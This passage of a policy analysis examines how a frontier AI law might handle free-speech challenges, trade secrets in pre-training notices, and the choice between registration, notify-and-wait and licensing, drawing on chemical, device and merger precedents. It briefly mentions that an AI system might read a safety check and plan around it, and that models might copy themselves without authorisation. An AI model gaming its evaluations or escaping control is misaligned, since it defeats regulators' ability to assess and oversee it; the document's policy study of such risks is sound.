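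The main reply is that weights, unlike source code, are billions of numbers that people run and hardly ever read. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. By that reasoning, the government could restrict a model because it can break into computers. The reply is less convincing for a model that explains how to make a pathogen, because the danger there is the information itself. In that case, the government would probably have to show that its restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. But that law covered advice given in coordination with the groups, whereas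 a developer publishes weights for everyone.

A similar question for models offered as a service is whether their outputs are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Other courts may disagree, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether outputs or weights are speech.

The procedure matters as well as the reason for the restriction. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system and set out what such a system would need to be constitutional. The censor must act within a short, fixed period, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proof there, and the court must decide promptly. A notify-and-wait rule with a short window, which lets the developer proceed if the regulator doesn't object in time, comes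 much closer to meeting these requirements than a licence does. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) later held that permit schemes that don't depend on the content of speech don't need all these safeguards.

If the *Freedman* requirements applied to model weights, they would rule out two of the strongest protections a drafter might want. The regulator could not block the release of weights by staying silent, and it could not object only because it lacked information, since it would have to prove its case. In case a court ruled that the requirements applied, Congress could include a fallback clause for weights that required the regulator to sue within a few days of objecting and asked the court to hold the release until it ruled. The regulator would then need its best evidence ready by the end of the review period.

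A training run raises these issues much less directly, because the company is running computers in private and hasn't yet communicated anything to the public. A developer could still cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use. The developer could argue that if the government can't single out the materials of speech, it can't single out the computing used to train a model that generates speech. But an objection to poor security has nothing to do with the content of the model's output, and the same rule would cover a model trained only to design proteins. The developer's argument would be stronger if officials blocked a run because they expected the model to contain too much knowledge of biology. That is another reason to limit objections before training to security and the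 accuracy of the notice.

A developer could challenge the notice requirement as compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The developer could argue that a safety case also forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. The government could reply that technical evidence for a safety review is very different from a company's views on political speech, and that drug companies already have to justify their products to the FDA. This reply would be stronger if the safety case went only to the regulator. A duty to hand over existing test results would be even easier to defend, because it would require only facts.

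## Protecting trade secrets in the notice

A developer that gives notice before training tells the regulator about its model months before anyone outside the company can use it. The hypothetical company files its first notice on 30 January and releases the model on 7 September, 220 days later. During that time, the facts in the notice could help rivals bring forward a competing launch or copy a training method. A report filed after the release reveals less, because rivals can by then buy access and test the model themselves. A company that doesn't trust the regulator to keep its notice private will put as little in it as possible.

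### What each part of a notice reveals

| Part of the notice | Who might want it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, compute and expected abilities | Rivals, and share traders if the company is listed | Time a competing product, estimate costs, or trade before the news is public |
| Data sources | Rivals and copyright owners | Buy the same data, or sue |
| Training methods | Rivals at home and abroad | Copy what worked and skip the failed experiments |
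| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Criminals | Learn which tasks the model helps with and which safeguards fail |
| Security measures and the cluster's location | Thieves and saboteurs | Plan a break-in |
| Weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Run the model and remove its safeguards |

Facts that look harmless can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the regulator published only the run's compute, 1.7 × 10^27 operations, and its length, 100 days. A rival that knew roughly how fast each chip worked could calculate that the company had about 200,000 of them, and then estimate the run's $960 million cost.

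Some of this information is less sensitive than companies may claim. Belfield points out that the largest clusters are increasingly hard to hide, partly because their power supplies are visible in satellite images. Developers already name their outside testers after training, so naming them earlier would do little harm. A company may also want to hide its data sources from copyright owners, but avoiding a valid lawsuit is not a good reason for the law to keep those sources secret.

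Security secrets can also stay sensitive longer than commercial secrets. A release date has no value to a rival after the release, but instructions for defeating a safeguard stay dangerous for as long as people use the model. Most existing confidentiality rules address only commercial secrets.

### Chemicals: a reason for each secret, and an expiry date

Section 14 of TSCA, the U.S. chemicals law, is the most detailed model for a drafter. It covers confidential business information (CBI), which a company asks the regulator to keep from the public and competitors. A company must claim protection when it files. It must state that it has kept the information private, that no other federal law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that others could not readily discover the information through reverse engineering. A company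 official must certify the claim.

The company must also justify most claims in writing, except for categories such as manufacturing processes, customers' names and production volumes. A new chemical's identity is exempt until the chemical first goes on sale. The company therefore has to provide less justification during the review, when a leak would do most damage, and more once rivals can buy the product and analyse it. While the identity is secret, the public sees a generic name that describes the chemical's structure as specifically as possible without revealing the identity. A frontier developer could similarly describe its model as "a language model with further training in operating computers".

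Section 14 does not protect health and safety studies of chemicals that need a premanufacture notice from disclosure, except for details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical or the proportions in a mixture. Whether the EPA can publish a study with the chemical's name has been controversial. Duvall and Franz (2018), writing from the industry side, argued that naming the chemicals would discourage innovation and drive jobs abroad. But a study showing that an unnamed chemical damages the liver is of little use to someone who works with chemicals.

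The EPA can share confidential information with its contractors, with states that agree to protect it, and with doctors treating people who may have been exposed. It must disclose the information if this is necessary to protect people from an unreasonable risk.

Since the 2016 amendments, protection for claims that need a written justification has lasted ten years, with no limit on the number of ten-year extensions. The first claims expired on 22 June 2026. According to the EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), a company must apply for an extension at least 30 days before its claim expires or lose protection. But if the EPA fails to send a warning or finish reviewing the application on time, the information stays secret. This is a sensible default, since published information can't be made secret again, but an understaffed agency will keep information secret for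 longer than intended.

### Why companies claim too much

For decades, chemical companies could easily claim secrecy. Denison's *Worse than we thought* summarises a 1992 study commissioned by the EPA, which found that about 70% of new-chemical notices filed from 1979 to 1982 claimed the chemical's identity was confidential. The EPA then stopped requiring companies to justify these claims when they filed, and by 1990 the share had reached 92%. Companies were also learning how the system worked, so the policy change may explain only part of the rise.

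Some confidentiality claims had little to do with competition. One company that had found a "highly unusual" health effect wanted to hide its name and the chemical's until it had done more research, to avoid causing concern. An AI developer with an alarming test result would have the same motive.

The EPA rarely checked whether the information companies claimed as confidential was really secret. In 2005 GAO reported that about 95% of notices contained some information claimed as confidential, while the agency challenged about 14 claims a year across all its chemical filings. Companies withdrew nearly all the challenged claims, but officials had chosen ones that already looked doubtful, so the withdrawals don't show that nearly all claims were false. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2010) found that the agency had no systematic way of checking claims, and that some of the supposed secrets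 appeared in the companies' own advertising. The EPA had also kept information on 530 chemicals confidential although nobody had asked it to.

The 2016 amendments require the EPA to review confidentiality claims within 90 days. It must review every claim that would keep secret the identity of a chemical already on sale, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need a justification. To meet the one-quarter requirement, EPA staff check every fourth submission that contains such claims. The results up to April 2025 are in the EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*.

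| Outcome | Cases | Share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 | 61% |
| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 | 28% |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,168 | 11% |

The EPA rejected at least one confidentiality claim in about 39% of the cases it decided. It was far more lenient at first. Early figures reproduced by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell show that it fully approved 523 of 572 cases and fully denied five, though the EPA has since changed how it counts cases. Some of the later denials may be due to missing paperwork, because EDF found that some companies had blacked out information without giving the required justification. The size of the backlog is unclear. The EPA lists 17,364 cases as still under review, but subtracting the completed cases from its stated total leaves 7,520.

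Companies claim far fewer secrets under a related law. Denison reports that in 1988 they made 23 trade-secret claims in more than 70,000 forms for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of pollution. That law required a justification with each claim and certification by a senior official, punished false claims, and limited secrecy to a few kinds of information. The comparison exaggerates the effect of these rules, because a company's waste reveals less about its plans than a new product does. But all of these rules would be easy to copy in an AI law. With about 24 full notices a year, an AI regulator could check every claim instead of one submission in four.

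Secrecy also slows the regulator's work. The Inspector General found that only EPA staff with special training and clearance could see confidential files, and that sharing them with other staff took a lot of time and labour. An AI regulator with a 45-day review period would need to clear its reviewers and any outside experts before a notice arrived.

### Hidden filings for devices and mergers

Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of information*, the FDA will normally disclose whether a company has filed a 510(k) for a medical device. But it will keep the filing's existence secret for 90 days if the device is not yet on sale, the company certifies that it has told no outsiders of its plans except paid advisers bound to secrecy, and the FDA agrees that the plans are confidential. If the FDA asks for more information, the 90 days run from the date it receives a complete filing. Within 30 days of clearing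 a device, the FDA must publish a summary of the safety and effectiveness data.

Applications for high-risk medical devices get more secrecy. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file*, the FDA may not reveal that an application exists until it approves the device, unless the application is already public knowledge. Patients may therefore never hear of an application that fails.

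Merger filings are even more secret. FTC's *Formal Interpretation No. 10* explains that the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act exempts them from public-records requests and forbids the agencies to publish them, except where relevant to a legal proceeding. When replying to an enquiry, FTC staff would not even confirm whether a filing existed (FTC, 2018). However, the agencies do publish a notice when they end a waiting period early, so companies that want a faster decision have to give up some secrecy.

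Under the merger rule, government bodies that the statute doesn't name can be denied access to a filing. In 1984 four state attorneys general asked the FTC for the filings on Texaco's purchase of Getty Oil. The FTC refused because the Act mentions disclosure to Congress but not to states, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Lieberman v. Federal Trade Commission*. An AI statute should therefore name every body that may receive a notice, such as state agencies or the UK's AI Security Institute, and require each to protect it.

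### Public-records requests and property rights

Any American can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and any "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information it obtained from a person. For decades, many courts treated information that companies were required to submit as confidential only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

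The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received from the federal food-stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It left open whether the promise is always necessary. Most of a frontier developer's notice would easily meet this standard, including results that are embarrassing but of no use to a rival.

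Congress can set a stricter test for a particular programme, as it did for chemicals. Section 14 of TSCA protects information only if it qualifies under Exemption 4 and the company has reason to expect substantial competitive harm if it is disclosed. An AI law could include the same competitive-harm condition.

Exemption 4 also does not cover the government's own work, because it applies only to information obtained "from a person". If the regulator's testers discovered how to defeat a model's safeguards, their report might not qualify unless it revealed something the company had submitted. Other exemptions might apply, such as the one for classified information, but the statute should protect dangerous findings expressly.

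The Constitution limits what Congress can make public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the EPA's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking of property. After 1978 the law stated that the EPA could disclose such data, and Monsanto submitted it anyway to sell its products, so disclosing it was not a taking.

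Before the first company files, a legislature should therefore decide what will become public. Even clear warning may not protect a disclosure law in court. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, although the companies knew the terms in advance. A developer could make a similar argument if the law required it to publish its full training method. It would have a much weaker case against publishing a summary of the model's dangers, which reveals little about how the developer built it.

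### Secrecy in AI laws and bills

California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. But they don't have to send the full version to the state, so officials may see only the public version. Incident reports and the confidential summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public-records law.

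Article 78 of the EU's AI Act puts most of the duties on officials. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only data that are strictly necessary for their work. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data when they no longer need them. The duty to delete is especially useful because deleted data can't be stolen. But it could also destroy evidence that a regulator needs to compare a company's forecasts over several years, so an AI statute should let officials keep a short record of each forecast and result.

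The FRONTIER Act would improve on California's rule. Under the U.S. House text, a developer could redact its public reports for similar reasons but would have to send the Department of Commerce a complete copy. Officials who thought a redaction in an outside assessor's report was too broad could ask for a review, which the department would have to finish within 30 days. Only staff with a specific need could see incident reports and the summaries of internal risks.

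The bill has two drafting problems. First, one provision would give officials only a redacted copy of the yearly compliance audit, while another seems to require the full version. Second, the bill exempts assessors' reports from "section 552", which is the whole Freedom of Information Act. Since 2009, a new law that creates such an exemption has had to cite the specific paragraph, 552(b)(3), so a newspaper could argue that the bill's exemption is invalid.

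Senator Warner's bill, S.5061, goes furthest, because it would require companies to make the weights available to the NSA, according to King & Spalding. Testers could then run the model without the company watching or limiting what they try. But if "make available" means sending a copy, each release would put a second set of weights at risk of theft, and at 24 models a year the agency's store would soon be one of the most valuable targets in the world. The bill would also create a public registry of frontier models, so a company could not keep a covered model's existence secret until release.

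### When someone breaks into the regulator's files

In January 2024 an intruder broke into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a website run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Chemical plants had used it to report which dangerous substances they held and how they guarded them. The intruder installed a program that allowed outside control of a remote-access device, and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data, and the files were encrypted, but it warned companies that the intruder might have seen their vulnerability assessments and security plans. The agency was still storing these files even though the programme had stopped running six months earlier, when Congress let its legal authority lapse.

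Advance notices could attract thieves because traders can profit from information that is not yet public. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and took unpublished company documents. The SEC later accused a group of traders of using them to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million. A notice that a listed company was about to use a much stronger model could be worth more to a trader than most earnings reports.

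Ordinary weaknesses in a regulator's computer systems can also put trade secrets at risk. The EPA's Inspector General has reported frequent technical problems in the agency's systems for confidential chemical data, according to the National Law Review. The EPA also warns companies not to send confidential information by email, because its email system isn't secure enough.

The surest protection is for the regulator not to hold the most dangerous material, though better security would help. The hypothetical company might lose a few months' lead if a thief took its whole notice, but a notice that included the model weights would also give the thief the product of a $960 million training run.

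### How much outsiders need to see

Outsiders can catch things that regulators miss. GAO described a study in which Illinois officials were allowed to see confidential chemical data. They used it to identify highly toxic substances for their emergency plans, and they found companies that had reported to the EPA but had apparently not filed the legally required reports with the state. Independent researchers could likewise notice that an AI developer had used an outdated test or given its model too little time to complete a task.

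Under the chemicals law, most safety studies become public, which helps people avoid harm from toxic chemicals. The same rule would be dangerous for some AI tests, because a full record of a model helping with a virus experiment could help someone cause harm. The public needs to know which dangers the developer tested for, how it ran the tests and whether the model passed, but not the model's answers. The regulator should withhold those because they are dangerous, even if they have no commercial value.

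If the regulator publishes a summary on the day a service is released, outsiders can still persuade it to restrict the service. Release day is too late when a company is publishing weights, so the summary should then appear at least two weeks before the review ends. The company would lose little, because everyone will be able to examine the model once the weights are published.

### Four levels of access

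A drafter could sort the contents of a notice into four levels:

- **Public record:** the company's name and the fact that it has filed.
- **Public summary:** the main test results, safeguards and conditions, in plain language.
- **Restricted file:** details that cleared officials and named outside experts can read on a secure system.
- **Inspection on the developer's premises:** material that reviewers can examine but the company doesn't hand over.

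Inspection protects weights best, but it lets the company control the reviewers' working conditions. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict note-taking by their private compliance auditors. A regulator couldn't accept such limits on its own reviewers, because it may need their notes as evidence to defend an objection in court. Its reviewers should be able to run their own tests without the company watching, and to keep their notes and results in the restricted file. They could use a digital fingerprint of the weights to check that they were testing the right version.

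The table applies these levels to the hypothetical company's two notices, filed on 30 January and 8 July.

| Item | Level | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of the January notice | Public record | In a quarterly list in April |
| Exact dates and compute | Restricted file | A broad range at release, exact figures a year later |
| Data | Sources in the restricted file; whether they include biological sequences in the summary | Summary at release |
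| Training method | Outline in the restricted file; code inspected on the premises | Outline after three years, unless the company justifies an extension |
| Forecast of abilities | Restricted file | At release, beside the actual results |
| The fact of the July notice | Public record | Within a week, or up to 90 days later if the model is still secret |
| Dangerous-capability results | Conclusions and methods in the summary; dangerous answers inspected on the premises | Summary at release; dangerous answers stay secret |
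| Security | Whether it meets the required level in the summary; details inspected on the premises | Summary at release; details stay secret while in use |
| Weights | Inspected on the premises | Only if the company publishes them |

The quarterly list prevents rivals from working out when training will start. If the regulator published the January notice immediately, anyone who knew the length of the review could calculate the date.

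The 90-day limit on keeping the July notice secret, borrowed from the rule for devices, matters most for models that a company never releases. If this company kept its model for its own staff, the public would still learn of the filing and get the summary by 6 October. The regulator would also delay its note on how the review ended until that date, and the time limit for suing would start only when the note appeared.

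For every other secret, the company would have to give a reason for secrecy when it filed, and a senior executive would have to certify that reason. A fee for each claim, which the 1992 chemicals study suggested, would not deter a large developer. A better deterrent would be to fine the company for any knowingly false claim and, unless the information was dangerous, to publish it.

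## Choosing between registration, notify-and-wait and licensing

A legislature also has to decide whether to have a waiting period at all. It could instead ask developers only to register, or require them to obtain a licence. Advocates of the three systems disagree partly because they are thinking of different situations, such as a regulator with no experts or a model that could kill thousands of people.

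### The case for licensing

In 2023, licensing was close to a mainstream position. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models before American politics turned against regulation. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress for a regulator like the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell list other early proposals to license the development or deployment of models, or the operation of large data centres.

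A veto is attractive mainly because it changes what companies do before they apply. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company needs to convince itself, so the company runs more tests. A company that expects to apply again with another product also has a reason to behave well. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes requiring developers to present a safety case before development begins and to deal with the regulator at every later stage, so that fewer unexpected dangers emerge after approval.

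*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a data centre would need one to run at more than 10^17 operations a second, and a company would need one to build an application on a licensed model. The regulator would automatically approve applications that added no significant capability. It could also ban some abilities, such as copying without authorisation or improving other AI systems, and delete systems that broke the ban.

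The threshold for data centres is very low. About 50 of Nvidia's B200 chips can reach 10^17 operations a second at their peak, and at that speed a run of 10^25 operations would take more than three years. The regulator would therefore have to license many operators that could not train a covered model alone. ControlAI would require them to track their hardware and check their customers, which might expose a run split between several sites. A register of data centres could serve much of the same purpose.

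### Where frontier AI fits approval rules badly

A drug regulator can pool the experience of thousands of patients because the molecule it approves is the same in every pill. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an AI model is not fixed in this way. Customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and a regulator may learn little about other versions from an incident with one.

Reviewers also don't know everything they should test for. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that an AI system might read the check and plan around it, a problem older industries never had.

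A model that fails its review can still cause harm if a thief copies it and runs it elsewhere, whereas a drug that fails its trials can usually sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. Reviewing a model only before it is sold would come too late to prevent that theft, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs might need approval too.

Enforcement takes many people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they promise to do after approval. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

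Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that licensing AI is impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with inspections but gave regulators no veto over ordinary medicines. Review before sale came in the 1930s, as pharmacology and statistics advanced. Regulators could likewise learn from applying lighter AI rules, although a severe disaster might happen first. Most of these difficulties would also make it harder for a regulator to object under notify-and-wait. They are most serious for licensing when no sound test exists, because the regulator must then refuse every model or approve some without good evidence.

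### The case for lighter rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of regulation for now is perhaps to reduce uncertainty about the risks. They would regulate the five to ten American companies at the frontier instead of individual models. Officials could then examine matters that a model review misses, such as how a company guards against sabotage by its own staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends starting with a narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report, so that a flood of minor reports doesn't hide the serious ones.

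In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that light rules can address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation, and that any heavier bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The veto matters to a bill's sponsor but has no bearing on whether a waiting period would work.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2026, would rely on inspection instead. Federal examiners would check each large developer against minimum safety standards, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the biggest banks. No model would need individual approval. Senior officials could halt dangerous work for 72 hours, and would have to ask a court for a longer halt. Private auditors might help later, because ARI expects the government to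 run short of capacity before competence. A developer would have to stop work while it disputed the adequacy of a safeguard with the government, which makes the plan stricter than it first appears.

According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto.

An industry-run body could write rules faster than Congress. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested letting companies work out rules they could operate under, with some form of certification. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, doubted that companies heading for record share offerings would restrain themselves at their shareholders' expense. Both remarks appear in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

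Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Warner's 45-day bill in September, objecting that it gave too much authority to a safety board and the Commerce Department. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Anthropic's draft bill takes a similar approach. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could halt a model only over an imminent threat on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic.

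That is a much higher bar than the company proposed in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, among others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the June framework would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, gave its evaluator no power to block deployment.

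Cruz has a point, because an official who can delay any model can also punish a company for its politics. But a judge needs someone else to gather the evidence. Under merger law, an agency investigates and a court decides. An AI law could do the same if the regulator had enough staff to prepare a case within weeks.

### What the middle path saves

Supporters of notify-and-wait can claim that it lets a regulator stop models without having to approve every one. Suppose a regulator has one review team and receives 24 models a year. Under licensing, a team that spends 45 days on each model decides about eight a year, and the other 16 join a growing queue. Under notify-and-wait, the same team could screen every model for 14 days, which would take 336 days and leave 29 for closer study. No harmless model would be held up in a queue, but a dangerous one might get only the 14-day screen.

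Notify-and-wait saves staff time mostly by separating easy models from hard ones, and a licensing agency can do that too. With the same number of staff, it could approve 18 easy models after two weeks and study the other six for longer. Compared with licensing that sorts models this way, notify-and-wait spares the agency only the work of justifying each approval. It also protects developers if the agency stops functioning.

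The choice therefore depends on the conditions in the table. The dividing lines are judgements.

| Condition | Registration wins if | Notify-and-wait wins if | Licensing wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of filers | There are too many to screen | Staff can screen all of them and most are routine | There are few, and each matters |
| Regulator's skill | It has few experts and needs to learn | It can recognise the worst cases | It can judge every case |
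| Harm | Small or repairable | Serious, but officials can still intervene later | Catastrophic and irreversible |
| Speed of change | Tests go out of date before officials can use them | Tests work for a few named dangers | Standards stay valid for years |
| Activity abroad | Developers can leave easily | Developers need the country's customers, or its allies run similar reviews | Few places can host the work, and they enforce similar rules |

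One country may need more than one column, for the same reason that services and published weights need different defaults.

### Rubber stamps

Critics could point out that about 98% of large American mergers pass without a second request. If an AI regulator never objected, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models were safe or nobody was reading the notices. Suppose 5% of models deserve an objection. A regulator that receives 24 notices a year would have a 29% chance of getting none for such a model in a given year. Over three years the chance falls to 2.5%, so a long record without objections should arouse suspicion.

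Objections may also be rare because companies fix problems before they file. An inspector could check whether reviewers are catching problems by slipping altered notices into their work, such as an old file with one alarming test result added, and counting how many they catch. These tests wouldn't help a regulator that had lost its staff. Congress could guard against that by setting a minimum budget, as it did for food packaging, and requiring licences in any year when funding fell below it.

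### Licensing by degrees

Opponents of regulation may fear that a review that allows release unless regulators object will become a licence once officials feel obliged to decide every case. Washington's voluntary reviews give them some reason for this fear. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. LawAI explains that, in practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public. Both LawAI and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the outcome as de facto licensing. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two senators asked in October about industry's influence on the review framework,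 which was still secret.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gradual move toward licensing, in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually obtain approval in advance.

A statute with a deadline and listed grounds for objection would probably restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, but it would also have to stop them from using export controls to get around those limits. No statute can prevent nervous reviewers from sending every model to the longer second stage. At 24 notices a year, that would take 1,416 team-days, about a third more than giving each model a full review from the start. Congress would then have a licensing system with an extra step, and should either restore the quick screen or openly fund licensing.

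### False assurance

Suppose a hospital buys a model because the developer advertises that it "passed federal review". The reviewers tested whether the model could help with weapons or hacking, but did not look at its medical advice. The hospital may check the model less carefully than it would have without the review.

The regulator's public summary would show which dangers it had tested, and the law could ban such advertising and keep developers fully liable for harm. Under ARI's plan, for example, no examination result would give a developer immunity or a presumption in its favour. Some buyers would still misunderstand, but more would be likely to under licensing, where officials do approve the product. False assurance is therefore a better argument for registration than for licensing.

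### When training or release moves abroad

If the regulator objected to the hypothetical company's model in August, the company might copy it to a data centre abroad. An American law could still forbid the company to offer the model to American customers from there. That ban would be much less useful if the company published the weights from its foreign office, because Americans could download them. To cover that case, the law would have to bind the company's foreign subsidiaries and treat sending the weights abroad as a release. It still couldn't reach a foreign developer with no American staff, assets or customers.

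*Who Can Say No?* considers supervision by contract and accepts that a laboratory facing an order to stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work. It proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers insist on supervision, which could extend a rule's reach across borders. It still concludes that lasting oversight will need statutes, including licensing.

Carpenter and Ezell warn that countries whose rules cost less to follow may attract laboratories and data centres, and that common standards matter more for AI than for drugs because the harm can spread. But competition between countries doesn't always weaken rules. Europe's drug approval was long looser than that of the United States, then moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. This precedent is only partly reassuring for AI, because a drug company needs permission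 in each country where it sells, while published model weights cross borders freely.

Countries could share the work of reviewing a model while each keeps its own power to object. Three consecutive 45-day reviews would delay a model by 135 days and require 84 days of testing. If the three regulators used one set of tests and decided at the same time, the delay could stay near 45 days, with 28 days of testing.

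Countries could go further and recognise each other's results, so that a model cleared in London needed only a short check in Washington. Companies would then have a reason to file with the most lenient regulator. A country should therefore recognise only completed reviews, and not a right to proceed gained because a foreign regulator ran out of time. Shared tests also spread mistakes, since if one team missed a danger, every country relying on its results would miss it too. Carpenter and Ezell worry that strong uniformity would leave regulators with fewer approaches to learn from. Each partner could run a few tests of its own to reduce both problems.

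### Five signs of failure

A regulator could publish the five figures below every year. With only 24 notices, one bad year might be due to chance, so the warning levels are meant to prompt an investigation.

| Sign that the system is failing | Figure that would reveal it | Suggested warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have stopped reading closely | Share of deliberately altered notices that they catch | Below 80% |
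| The review is turning into licensing | Share of notices that go to the second stage | Above half for two years running |
| Silence is replacing decisions | Number of review periods that end with required tests unfinished | More than two a year |
| Buyers mistake a completed review for approval | Share of business customers who tell a survey that the regulator approved the model | Above a quarter |
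| Dangerous work is escaping the rule | Number of models, at home or abroad, that match a reviewed model on a dangerous ability but had no notice | Any |
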